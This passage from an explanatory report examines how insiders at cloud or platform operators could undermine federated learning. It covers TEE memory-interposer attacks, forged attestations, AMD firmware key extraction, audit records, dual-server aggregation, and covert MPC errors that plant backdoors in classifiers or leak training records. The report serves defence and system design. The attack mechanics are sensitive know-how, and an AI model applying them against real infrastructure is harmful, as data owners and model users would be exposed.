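Eichner and colleagues suggest that organisations could also pool their data in TEEs, which would be much simpler than running federated training across several companies. This may be reasonable for the warehouses, since pictures of shirts and shoes are not very sensitive. Banks should be more cautious with customer records. They could keep the records on their own premises and send only encrypted updates to an aggregator in a TEE. If the TEE's protection failed, an insider would get the updates but would still have to extract the records from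 them.

### What the operator can still see and do

Google's operator can see which uploads the program uses in each round, but not what they contain. Daly and colleagues would like to hide the choice of uploads too, because the system could then guarantee stronger privacy with the same amount of noise. Cheu and colleagues add that the operator can observe the length of the encrypted data, the timing of the programs and their patterns of memory access. On a platform for four warehouses, the operator could estimate how many pictures an upload contains from its length, unless the warehouse padded it with meaningless data.

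The keys' expiry dates are not fully reliable either, because a TEE has no trustworthy clock of its own. Phones refuse to upload if the key service's time is clearly wrong, but Eichner and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could supply outdated times after the upload to keep the data readable longer than promised.

The guarantees protect privacy much more than they protect the quality of the model. The operator handles the encrypted uploads, so an insider could withhold some of them or add uploads from invented phones. The noise limits what these attacks can reveal about a real phone, but the invented data can still bias the model. The finished model also leaves the TEE unencrypted, so participants need a signed hash or something similar to detect changes made before delivery.

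An employee who can sign and publish access policies could also publish one whose program releases the raw data. Phones would accept the policy because it is signed and in the log. Outsiders could discover this by reading the log, though perhaps after some phones had uploaded their data under the new policy. Data uploaded before the new policy was published would stay safe because they are bound to the old one.

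Eichner and colleagues propose letting devices require a second signature, for example from an independent auditor. Google's production system did not use this option as of the paper's March 2025 revision. A group of companies should insist on it, because the operator's employees could not introduce a new program on their own if every warehouse, or an auditor that all the warehouses trust, had to sign each policy.

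### Proving what happened without keeping secrets

In *ExclaveFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2026) focus on tampering. They doubt that TEEs can reliably keep secrets, and point out that this also weakens attestation. A program in a TEE typically proves its identity once and then uses a secret key to protect its connection. An attacker who obtains that key through a side channel can send any update over the connection, and it will still appear to come from the approved program.

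An alternative is the *exclave*, a protected environment that prevents interference with a program but doesn't rely on hiding its data. The only secret is the key that signs attestations, which stays in a separate security processor that ordinary software can't reach. Even an insider who could read everything in the exclave could not forge its results.

Each step of the training runs in an exclave and leaves a signed record. The record contains hashes of the step's inputs, the measurement of its program and hashes of its outputs. Suppose the operator leaves out warehouse D. With the hashes shortened to two characters, the records of one round might look like this:

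| Step | Inputs | Program | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trains | Model 3f, dataset 81 | Training | Update a1 |
| B trains | Model 3f, dataset 5c | Training | Update b2 |
| C trains | Model 3f, dataset 90 | Training | Update c3 |
| D trains | Model 3f, dataset 27 | Training | Update d4 |
| Operator averages | Updates a1, b2, c3 | Averaging | Model 9e |

An auditor joins two records wherever an output of one is an input of the other, producing a graph of the whole training, from the datasets to the finished model. Here the updates from A, B and C lead to the average, but d4 has no outgoing link, so the auditor can see that D is missing.

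Other kinds of tampering also leave traces. If an insider changed D's update on its way to the aggregator, the averaging step would have an input that no training step produced. If the operator sent D a different model, D's record would not begin with 3f. A changed averaging program would have the wrong measurement, and a model altered before delivery would not have the hash 9e. The operator can store the records itself, because altering one would break its signature and deleting one would leave a gap.

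The auditor needs to know what the complete graph should look like. If the operator never sent D the model for this round, D would have no record, and the graph would look like that of an ordinary round with three participants. The warehouses should therefore agree on the list of participants in advance, as with the cryptographic authenticators.

The records contain only hashes, so the auditor doesn't need to see the pictures. Each participant commits to its dataset before training and can't change it between rounds without detection. ExclaveFL doesn't detect data that were already harmful at the start, but it can show whether a participant ran an agreed program to clean them.

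### What ExclaveFL costs

Guo and colleagues tested the system with four participants over ten rounds. They compared it with the same training on ordinary virtual machines, and trained two of the models on Nvidia GPUs that have their own TEE protection.

| Model | Task | Loss of training speed |
|---|---|---|
| MobileBERT | Finding disease names in text | 5% |
| DistilGPT2 | Language modelling | 6% |
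| BERT | Finding disease names in text | 8% |
| VGG9, a small relative of VGG-16 | Sorting pictures | 9% |
| GPT-2 | Language modelling | Under 10% |
| LeNet | Sorting pictures | 11% |

Ordinary TEEs alone slowed training by 1 to 7%. Much of the additional slowdown came from running the steps in separate virtual machines and sending the model between them. The signatures added very little time. Signing a record took about 4 milliseconds, and hashing one gigabyte took 0.7 seconds. For 100 participants and 1,000 rounds, an auditor needed 19 seconds to check all the signatures and build the graph.

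ExclaveFL needs far less computation than the zero-knowledge proofs of Lesaignoux and colleagues, and it works with any aggregation program, including filters too complicated for such proofs. But its guarantee depends on the chip. Guo and colleagues assume that nobody carries out advanced physical attacks, such as extracting the signing key from the security processor, which could let an attacker forge records.

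The prototype is also weaker than the design. True exclaves need changes to AMD's firmware, which only AMD can make. Guo and colleagues therefore used a software substitute that keeps the signing key on the main processor, in a more privileged part of the virtual machine. That part shares caches with programs that an attacker may control, so a side channel could in principle reveal the key. Until AMD changes the firmware, ExclaveFL doesn't completely remove the weakness it was designed to avoid. The speed measurements are still a good guide to how fast the full design would run, because requesting a signature from AMD's real security processor took less than 7 milliseconds.

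ExclaveFL detects tampering but can't prevent it, so the timing of the audit matters. If the warehouses check the graph only once a year, they may use a biased model for months. Since the check takes seconds, they could run it before using each finished model, or after every round. An insider could still disrupt training by making audits fail, but could not use tampering to get a biased model accepted.

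The system doesn't guarantee that updates stay hidden from the operator, although the prototype runs in encrypted virtual machines, which hide them as well as any other TEE does. Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation for stronger privacy. A side channel at the aggregator would then reveal only masked updates and their sum, and the audit would still detect a changed average.

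## What can an insider with physical access do to protected hardware?

A TEE is meant to keep out the operator's administrators, but the operator usually also owns the building and the machine. Asad and colleagues, who work for Confidential.ai, acknowledge this difficulty. SEV-SNP is designed to protect against the company that runs the hypervisor, but it relies on the company that houses the hardware not to tamper with it. In today's clouds, these are typically the same company. A technician who takes memory from a switched-off machine gets only encrypted data, but the design does not guarantee this for a technician who attaches equipment to a running machine.

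That gap used to look small because the equipment was expensive. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work put the cost at about $170,000. But in autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that cost less than $1,000 each.

### Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail

All three attacks use a small device between the processor and the memory, and all exploit the fact that server TEEs encrypt memory *deterministically*, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted data as long as the key doesn't change. Someone watching the memory can therefore recognise repeated values, and someone who can redirect the traffic can also feed the processor old encrypted data, which it will decrypt correctly. AMD's table of memory pages doesn't prevent this, because the device acts after the chip has made its checks.

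In the table, SGX is Intel's protection for single programs, and TDX is its protection for whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the newer type of memory.

| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon, AMD servers with DDR4 | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Fourth- and fifth-generation Intel Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 |
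| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Access needed | Brief access to the motherboard, and control of the host's software | Physical access to the server | Physical access to the server, and control of its operating system |
| Reads protected data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changes protected data | Yes | No | No |
| Defeats attestation | Yes, on AMD | Yes, on Intel | Yes, on Intel |

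Battering RAM is a device from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. It behaves normally at first, then "turns malicious" at the flip of a switch, according to the researchers quoted in The Hacker News (2025). SecurityWeek reports that it gives access to any data that SGX protects and breaks attestation on fully patched AMD systems. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff as possible attackers and warns that the attack leaves no trace.

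WireTap, an attack developed by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes the memory, yet it can steal the key an Intel machine uses to sign its attestations. This takes 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

TEE.fail extends this work to DDR5. Chuang and colleagues stole attestation keys from an Intel server that passed Intel's checks as fully up to date. On AMD, they did not get the attestation key, but they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, even though the processor had a new feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor. An insider who took an aggregator's signing key could alter the finished model and give it a valid signature. The key that decrypts the participants' updates is also in the virtual machine's memory, so it is probably at risk too.

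The audit records of ExclaveFL's prototype may also be vulnerable, because the key that signs them is kept inside the virtual machine. Anyone who stole the key could forge a record showing no problem in a biased training round. The full design avoids this because it relies on AMD's security processor, which TEE.fail did not break.

### What a forged attestation means for the participants

An employee who has stolen the attestation key of an Intel server can write an attestation that contains the measurement of the approved aggregator and the employee's own public key, then sign it with the stolen key. The attestation passes all of warehouse D's checks, so D encrypts its update with the employee's public key and sends it to a program that D never approved. This program can copy the update, leave it out of the average or return an altered model, so one stolen key brings back all three original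 risks.

The damage can be greater on a platform that stores encrypted datasets and releases the decryption keys to any program with the right attestation, as Google's keyboard system does. An insider who forged an attestation there could decrypt data that participants uploaded long before the theft. Google's system runs on AMD hardware, so the insider would need an attack that defeats AMD's attestation.

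A stolen Intel key also works away from the machine it came from. Chuang and colleagues could use such a key to sign forged attestations on any processor. An employee therefore needs to reach a server in the data centre only once. The employee could avoid even that by buying a similar server, extracting its key at home and redirecting the participants' traffic to it. The participants would not notice, because an ordinary attestation does not include the server's location.

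Moving the training to graphics processors doesn't solve the problem. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that Nvidia's protection for these processors works only with a TEE on the main processor, and fails if an attacker breaks into the protected virtual machine. Chuang and colleagues presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own while running the work without protection.

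An insider may not need to forge an attestation if participants rely on the provider to check it. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, criticises Microsoft's attestation service as a proprietary black box whose signature customers must trust. Participants should check the chip maker's signature themselves.

### Should the chip makers have prevented this?

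Intel and AMD both say they never promised protection against such attacks. Intel wrote in a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), that the new research did not change its position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD announced in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) that it planned no fix for Battering RAM, and four weeks later it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

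Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. The version of SGX for personal computers resisted such attacks because it encrypted the same data differently at every write, but it supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. The server version gave up this defence to support up to a terabyte. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

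Critics find the makers' answer inadequate. The security writer Bruce Schneier accepts that the attacks require physical access, but argues that customers buy the products to guard against exactly that (Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*). Chuang and colleagues point out that many applications use TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator.

For a warehouse that wants protection from the provider's staff, the critics have the better argument, because a correctly defined threat model does not provide that protection. The hardware makers are still right about what their documents promise, and Asad and colleagues even take the attacks as confirmation that physical tampering belongs outside the threat model.

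TEEs still offer some protection against insiders despite these attacks. A hypervisor administrator who works remotely cannot attach anything to the memory. A technician can attach a device, but TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system, and AMD describes the Battering RAM attacker as someone with both privileged and physical access. If the provider assigns these jobs to different people, two employees have to collude. A large cloud provider can probably separate the jobs, but at a small hosting company the same person may repair and administer the servers.

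In August 2026, AMD disclosed another attack that requires physical access and could run an attacker's code on the security processor. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the attack falls outside the threat model, but AMD has still released fixes for its EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server processors. Participants can insist on the fixed firmware, but there is no fix for the memory attacks.

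### Stealing AMD's attestation secret with software alone

An insider doesn't need to enter the data centre to attack one generation of AMD processors. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the secret behind the attestations of EPYC 7003 (Milan) processors, the first to offer SEV-SNP.

Every AMD server chip contains a root secret. The chip applies a one-way hash to this secret many times and gives the firmware only the result. The newer the firmware version, the fewer times the chip applies the hash. Firmware can calculate the keys of older versions by hashing further, but it can't reverse the hash to get the keys of newer ones. An attacker who breaks into an old version should therefore be able to forge only attestations that show the old version number, which participants can reject.

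Shen and Qin got around this in two steps:

1. With an attack called MilanLaunchy, they made the chip load flawed firmware from before a 2021 fix and ran their own code on the security processor.
2. With an attack called BadFuse, they recovered the root secret. The chip blocks software from reading the secret but not from altering it, and the alterations gave the secret away.

With the root secret, an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD has not released yet. The attacker can then forge an attestation that shows the latest firmware version.

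The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to replace its firmware, which server management tools often allow remotely. Some of the operator's host administrators have this access. One version of BadFuse restarts the machine 256 times, which a provider might notice, but the other version avoids this.

AMD and the researchers disagree about how much this matters. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the first step a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that is impossible on modern firmware. Shen and Qin reply that the chip still accepts the old firmware, so an attacker can reinstall it. When they reported BadFuse, AMD answered that no action seemed necessary because the attack depends on MilanLaunchy. This answer is weak because the versioned keys were AMD's way of making old firmware harmless, and BadFuse defeats them.

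AMD's later Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors check the firmware again after decrypting it, which blocks the first step. Participants should therefore refuse attestations from Milan processors, whatever firmware version they show. AMD issues a certificate for each chip, so a stolen Milan secret can't produce an attestation that appears to come from a newer chip.

### Guards and cameras

Data centres have guards, locked cages and cameras. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends cloud providers as hosts for TEEs partly for this reason, and adds that the locations of their data centres are often secret. These measures work well against outsiders, and also against a platform company that rents its machines from a cloud provider, because that company's staff can't get in either.

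Technicians are allowed into the data center and routinely open servers and replace memory, so a recording of an attack might look like an ordinary repair. The provider could send technicians in pairs and check every server shutdown against a repair order, since installing a device between the processor and the memory normally requires switching the machine off. These rules are sensible, but participants have to take the provider's word that staff follow them.

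Building security also doesn't protect against a tampering device that arrives with the server. SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers consider tampering during manufacture or shipping a realistic threat. To catch one, the provider would have to inspect new memory modules before installing them.

### AMD's memory check

In December 2024, researchers announced BadRAM, an attack in which a memory module reports a larger size than it has. Two addresses then lead to the same memory, and an attacker can use one to overwrite protected data at the other. AMD responded with firmware that checks for such duplicates when the machine starts. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* lists the updates for its third- and fourth-generation server processors and describes a flag in the attestation that shows whether the machine passed the check.

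Participants can verify this defence themselves, and it works the same way against outsiders and employees. However, it detects only duplicates that exist while the check is running. Battering RAM creates its duplicates after the check has finished, as Shen and Qin point out, and TEE.fail doesn't create any, so a technician with either device would pass the check.

Participants should still require the flag, because doing so blocks BadRAM and has no downside for them. AMD also lists the flag as the sign that a machine has the fixes for the attack disclosed in August 2026.

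### Proof that a machine is in a known data centre

If the hardware is safe only in a guarded building, participants need to know that it is in one. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the usual attestation with a second one from a *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM), a security chip whose certificate comes from the cloud provider. It links the two so that an attacker can't take them from different machines. The prototype runs on Intel TDX in Google's cloud. The method doesn't yet work on AMD's processors because they don't record enough about a running virtual machine.

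Other methods use each processor's unique number. Google publishes a registry in which customers can look up whether a TDX machine belongs to Google, according to Flashbots, where several of the *Proof of Cloud* researchers work. In Sakurai's system, the organisation that owns a machine signs a certificate for the processor's number, and the participant compares it with the number in the attestation. Sakurai's method works on both AMD and Intel processors and adds about 5 milliseconds, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM's signature.

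These proofs stop an outsider who passes off a machine at home as part of a cloud. They also stop an employee who redirects the participants' traffic to such a machine, unless the employee can add it to the provider's list. The provider should therefore require several people to approve each entry, or let others maintain the list. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, an industry group, keeps its own registry. zkVerify (2025), one of its members, describes a ceremony in which several members jointly examined five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb.

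None of the methods stops a technician inside the listed data centre. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines and leaves physical security to the organisation. Rezabek and colleagues trust the data centre because the provider would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by attacking its own hardware, but this reasoning does not extend to individual technicians.

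A proof based only on the processor's number can also be forged. A technician who steals the attestation key of a listed Intel server can forge attestations at home that carry that server's number and match the list. An administrator could do the same with the root secret of a listed Milan machine without visiting the data centre. Requiring a TPM's signature makes this harder, because the attacker must also obtain a matching signature from the listed machine.

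Proof of Cloud is still useful because it names the company whose technicians the participants have to trust. In *Mind the Gap*, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) argue that the makers already assume a trustworthy data centre, and that participants should be able to verify that assumption. Once participants know the company, they can follow the advice in *Attestable Audit* and choose a host with no reason to attack either side. If one company ran the aggregator and another owned the machines, an administrator at the first would have to collude with a technician at the second. In the warehouse case, the cloud provider does both, so the administrator and the technician may be colleagues.

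## Does sharing the aggregation among several operators remove the weak point?

An insider can find an accomplice more easily among colleagues than at another company. Several designs therefore spread the aggregation over multiple servers, which different companies could run.

### The same average on every node

Kalapaaking and colleagues designed such a system for the warehouses. It replaces the single aggregator with a *blockchain*, a shared record that several machines (*nodes*) each store and extend only by agreement. Every node has a processor with Intel's SGX, whose protected areas are called *enclaves*. A round works like this:

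1. Each warehouse trains its local model and sends it to all the nodes.
2. Each node passes the local models to its enclave, which decrypts them and calculates the weighted average.
3. The enclave signs the aggregated model with its attestation key.
4. The nodes check one another's signatures through Intel's attestation service and compare the hashes of their models.
5. If the hashes agree, the nodes add the model to the blockchain. The warehouses download it and check it against the record before using it.

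According to the paper's text, a model is accepted if a majority of nodes produced it, but the paper's algorithm requires all the hashes to match. With five nodes, an insider would need to corrupt three to get a biased model past the majority rule. If all the hashes must match, the insider would need to corrupt all five, but could stop the training by corrupting one. The nodes must also add up the local models in the same order, because rounding can otherwise change the last digit of a parameter and therefore the whole hash.

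Comparing hashes from several nodes can expose an omission that a single enclave can't detect. An enclave averages whatever its host machine delivers, so an administrator can leave out warehouse D by withholding its local model. With five nodes, the hash from that administrator's node would differ from the other four. But if an insider removed D's model before it reached any node, all five hashes would match. The enclave's signature wouldn't reveal the omission either, because the enclave signs only the result, not a list of the models it averaged.

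Although extra nodes make the model harder to bias, they weaken privacy. Every node receives every local model, so an insider who breaks into any one enclave, for instance with one of the SGX attacks described earlier, gets the updates of all the warehouses.

### Who encrypts the local models?

The paper gives two accounts of who encrypts the local models. In one, each warehouse encrypts its local model before sending it, and only the enclave decrypts it. In the other, the node encrypts the local models before passing them to its enclave, using a key the two share.

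Under the second account, the node's administrator could copy every update without attacking the enclave. The first account is safer, but only if the enclave alone holds the key. Kalapaaking and colleagues say that each warehouse agrees on a key with "the blockchain network", and leave the details to standard methods. If the node's ordinary software takes part in that exchange, the administrator can read the models under the first account too.

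To close this gap, each warehouse should check the enclave's attestation and then agree on a key with the enclave directly. In the published design, the nodes check the attestations, but only after the averaging, when the warehouses have already sent their models.

### What the tests measured

Kalapaaking and colleagues tested the system with 2 to 40 edge servers, the machines that train the local models at the warehouses. Aggregating VGG-16 models from 40 servers took 21.8 seconds with SGX and 19.1 seconds without. Storing an aggregated model on the blockchain took about 100 milliseconds with 5 nodes and 230 milliseconds with 20. These delays are small for a system that trains for many rounds.

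However, the VGG-16 figure may come from a smaller version of the network, because forty models with 138 million parameters each would take up about 22 gigabytes, and the machines had 16.

Accuracy was slightly lower with SGX:

| Network | Pictures | Without SGX | With SGX | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 95.7% | 93.6% | 2.1 |
| LeNet | Clothes | 93.2% | 90.8% | 2.4 |
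| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 87.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 70.4% | 2.9 |

This difference in accuracy is odd, because an enclave does the same arithmetic as the rest of the processor, and averaging the same models should give the same result. It probably comes from the software or from variation between training runs, and is not good evidence that SGX itself reduces accuracy.

The tests measured speed and accuracy and did not include any attacks on the system. The paper's conclusion that adversaries cannot steal or alter the models during aggregation therefore rests on the design and on trust in SGX. All the nodes ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so one insider there could in principle have reached every node. Using a single cloud is reasonable for a speed test, but the paper doesn't say who should run the nodes in practice, and the protection against a dishonest cloud employee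 depends mainly on that.

### Splitting each update between two servers

Participants can give each server a part that is useless on its own, rather than a full copy. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) does this with a computation server and a verification server. Each warehouse shares a secret key with the verification server, and both use it to generate the same random numbers. The warehouse subtracts one of these numbers from its value and sends the difference to the computation server.

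| Warehouse | Value | Random number | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 12 | −7 |
| B | 7 | −3 | 10 |
| C | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Sum | 21 | 13 | 8 |

The computation server has only the last column, and the verification server has only the random numbers. Their sums, 8 and 13, add up to 21. To avoid revealing this total to each other, the servers use another secret number, say 10, which the participants also know. The verification server subtracts it and sends the computation server 13 − 10 = 3. The computation server then sends the participants 8 + 3 = 11, and they add the 10 back to get 21.

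Neither server can read the aggregated model, so an insider can't easily retrain it to add a backdoor. This is an advantage over most other secure aggregation protocols.

The computation server could still send 15 instead of 11, which would change the result to 25. To detect this, the participants give each update a tag, as in the scheme of Bottoni and colleagues. Here they multiply each parameter by a secret number and add up the products. For an update with the parameters 5 and 2 and the secret numbers 3 and 4, the tag is 3 · 5 + 4 · 2 = 23. The tags of several updates add up to the tag of their sum. The participants calculate the tag of the model they receive and compare it with the sum of the tags, which they get with the verification server's help. An insider at one server who doesn't know the secret numbers has at most about a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of getting a false result accepted.

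The method is fast. With 1,000 participants and 20,000 parameters, each participant needed 18 milliseconds per round, the computation server 270 and the verification server 384. A tag is eight bytes regardless of the model's size. If the times grow in proportion to the model, a participant with VGG-16 would need about two minutes per round. The participant would also upload 1.1 gigabytes, twice the usual size, because the scheme uses eight bytes per parameter.

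Zhou assumes that the two servers don't collude and that the participants follow the protocol. The second assumption is risky when the participants are competitors. All participants know the secret numbers, so one of them could give the numbers to an employee at the computation server. If the numbers were 3 and 4, the employee could add 4 to the first parameter and subtract 3 from the second, and the tag would stay the same because 3 · 4 − 4 · 3 = 0. The other participants would accept the altered model, although their updates would remain private.

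Either server could also leave out warehouse D by claiming that D's message never arrived, because the servers include only participants that both have heard from. As with the earlier authenticators, the tags would still match. If the warehouses weight their updates by picture count, the tagged sum includes the total count, so they would see 9,000 pictures instead of 10,000. But they couldn't tell whether D's connection had failed or a server had left D out.

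### Screening updates on several servers

Zhou's servers can't screen out harmful updates, because neither can compare them. *PRoVeFL* is designed to combine privacy, screening and verification. It uses two or more servers, at least one of which must be honest. The servers create a joint key for homomorphic encryption, and each keeps one part of the decryption key, so they can decrypt data only if all of them take part. Each participant splits its update into one piece per server, encrypts the pieces and sends them out.

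To compare the updates, the servers use a random number r that no single server knows. The participants multiply their encrypted parameters by r, and the servers decrypt only the results of comparisons. In the earlier example, D submitted 4.40 to push up the average, while A had 0.50 and B had 0.60. If r is 50, the difference between A and B appears as 5 and the difference between A and D as 195. The servers can see that D's value is unusual without knowing any of the values. Sorting and discarding updates is much faster with the decrypted differences than with encrypted numbers.

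Participants also publish a commitment to each parameter, and the servers use these to check one another's calculations. If a check fails, the honest server withholds its part of the decryption key and the round stops. An insider at one server can therefore halt the training but should not be able to get a false result accepted. The paper claims protection as long as one server is honest, but its proofs cover only the case where a single server is corrupted.

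With 200 participants, 500,000 parameters and two servers, applying a simple limit on the size of each parameter took a participant 0.73 seconds and a server 3.5 seconds. ELSA, an earlier two-server system, took 38 and 31 seconds, respectively. More complicated screening can require a lot of communication when there are many participants. Krum, a rule that selects the update closest to the others, required 26 gigabytes for 200 participants with 100,000 parameters, but only 0.11 gigabytes for ten. Krum is still a poor choice for a few competitors, because it uses the selected update as the new model, which reveals one participant's full update to everyone.

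All these tests ran on one machine, and the largest model had 818,000 parameters. They measure how much computing the system needs, but not how it would perform across companies with separate data centres.

The commitments also appear to have a serious flaw. Unlike those of Lesaignoux and colleagues, they contain no random number to hide the parameter. *PRoVeFL* publishes gʷ, where g is a public number and w the parameter, and relies on w being hard to work out. This is true if w can be any number in an enormous range, but a parameter between −1 and 1, rounded to four decimal places, has only about 20,000 possible values. An insider could calculate gʷ for all of them and look up the published values to find each participant's parameters.

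The random number r has a weakness too. The servers use the same r for the whole round, so the ratios between the hidden values stay visible. Under a rule called FLTrust, the servers compare each update with their own reference update. They decrypt each parameter multiplied by r and by the matching number in the reference, and they can divide out the reference number. The simplest gradient inversion then divides one result by another, which cancels r and may let the insider recover the input to a layer. The scheme adds some noise, but too little to change the order of the values. Until someone repairs both problems, it would be unwise to rely on *PRoVeFL* to hide updates from any of its operators.

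### What one dishonest server can do when nobody checks

Many systems that divide data between servers have no checks on what the servers do. They use *secure multiparty computation* (MPC), in which servers compute on secret data that none of them can read alone, and some run the whole training this way. The more efficient versions assume that every server is at most honest-but-curious. Supporters of this assumption argue that established companies wouldn't cheat, because they could be caught and lose their reputation.

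Jagielski, Escudero and colleagues (2025), in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC*, show that a server can cheat with little risk of being noticed. When the servers multiply two secret numbers x and y, a dishonest one can change the result to

x · y + e

The attacker can choose the error e but sees neither x nor y. Training consists largely of multiplications, so it has many chances to add errors.

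To insert a backdoor into a simple classifier, the attacker trains a model on similar data of its own, works out how examples with the trigger would change that model, and adds the same changes to the secret training as errors. For a small neural network, the attacker makes one neuron respond to the trigger and push the output towards the chosen class. On pictures of clothes, the network assigned 90% of pictures with the trigger to that class, while its accuracy on pictures without the trigger stayed at 86%.

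The errors can also undermine privacy, even though the attacker never sees the data during training. Jagielski and colleagues used them to exaggerate the effect of a chosen record, as if it had the wrong label, so that the finished model memorized it more strongly. The attacker then checked whether the record was in the training data, using a test that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand records that weren't. For a small neural network on one dataset, the errors raised the share of training records the attacker could identify from 0.8% to 46.6%.

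An attacker could also recover pictures by making one picture's gradient 10,000 times larger in the last training step, so that the finished model consisted mostly of that picture. For a neural network, the average pixel error was 3.6%. The model was then no better than guessing, so participants would certainly notice, but only after the attacker had the picture.

An insider could also target a single participant. In a test with census data from five US states, an attack targeting California's records reduced accuracy by 7.2 points for California and by an average of 2.7 points for the other states. The attacker needs to know which records come from the target, but the operator of a platform for a few named companies may well know this.

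These attacks apply to servers that do the training. Servers that only add up updates don't multiply secret numbers, but they can add an error to the sum even more directly, which is why Zhou's scheme needs tags. Jagielski and colleagues simulated the protocols and used small models, so the exact success rates may differ in real systems. Their main point, which doesn't depend on those rates, is that several of the attacks barely affect accuracy, so a company could cheat this way with little risk to its reputation.

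Protocols that withstand malicious servers stop all these attacks but run more slowly. As a compromise, Jagielski and colleagues suggest protecting only the step that turns a model's scores into probabilities, which takes less than 1% of the computing time in one system. That would stop the attack that exposes training records, but not the backdoors described above.

### Training without a server

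Participants can also do without an operator. In *decentralised* federated learning, each participant sends its model to some or all of the others and averages the models it receives. For example, four warehouses could exchange models every round, so no cloud employee could bias the result. But each warehouse's staff could read its competitors' models, which the operator was meant to prevent.

In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025) studied what a participant can learn if it also interferes with the training. They call this attacker a "maliciously curious client". The attacker estimates the participants' average gradient from two successive shared models and searches for pictures that would produce a matching gradient. It also sends harmful updates to keep the model badly trained, because the gradients of a badly trained model reveal more.

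The experiments used ten participants and small pictures of digits and clothes. The attacks that disrupted training most tended to give the best reconstructions. When the attacker reversed the direction of its own updates, the model's accuracy on digits fell from 81.4% to 48.1%. The other participants would notice this drop but might not know who caused it.

Some defences helped the attacker. Rules that discard unusual updates leave fewer updates in the average and can slow training, both of which may make reconstruction easier. During the first 20 rounds, adding stronger noise for differential privacy sometimes led to better reconstructions. Encryption doesn't prevent the attack because every participant receives the shared model in readable form.

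Yue and colleagues kept a trusted central server, so their attacker saw only the average of ten updates. Without a server, a participant that receives its neighbours' models separately should find reconstruction even easier, although the study didn't test this.

Neighbours in a decentralised network can use secure aggregation to show one another only sums, but overlapping sums can reveal individual values. For example, if one participant learns that A, B and C add up to 21, and another learns that A and B add up to 12, together they can work out that C's value is 9. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) is about reconstruction attacks on secure aggregation in these networks.

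Training without a server therefore suits organisations, such as hospitals in the same public health service, that trust one another more than they trust any outside company. Competing banks or warehouses are probably better off with two or more independent operators.

### What independence requires

Zhou suggests using different cloud providers, separate administrative bodies, or servers in different regions or countries, and expects contracts and conflicting interests to prevent collusion. Using different regions is not enough to stop an insider if the same provider runs the servers, because the same engineers may release software to all of them and the same administrators may have access to them.

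The operators should be separate companies with separate owners, and neither should be the other's subcontractor. They also must not share staff or outside contractors. As an invented example, suppose each of two operators has a 0.5% chance per year of employing somebody willing and able to misuse its server. If these risks are independent, the chance that both do in the same year is one in 40,000, and the two insiders would still have to find each other. Now suppose both operators use the same maintenance firm, and there is a 0.1% chance per year that one of its technicians is dishonest and can reach both servers. That risk alone is one in 1,000, which is 40 times the chance that both operators independently employ such an insider.

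Shared software can defeat the separation even if no operators collude. If all the operators install the same aggregator from one supplier, a dishonest developer there can bias the average on every node. The hashes would still match because every node would make the same change. Each operator should have its own staff review the source code, build the program and decide when to install updates. Two independently written programs would be safer, but they would have to round numbers identically for their hashes to match.

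Two separate companies may rent machines from the same cloud, which is easy to overlook. An administrator there who can read the memory of both of Zhou's servers can recover every update by adding its two halves together. The contracts should name the company that owns each machine, and participants should ask for technical proof of each machine's location where the hardware supports it.

The warehouses could avoid some of these problems by running the nodes themselves. But in the design of Kalapaaking and colleagues, each warehouse would then have all its competitors' local models on a machine that its own technicians can open. With Zhou's scheme, a cloud provider could run the computation server, and an auditing firm could run the verification server in a different company's data centre. The auditing firm would need a server that can keep up with training and people to maintain it, so this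 arrangement is more realistic for banks than for four warehouses.
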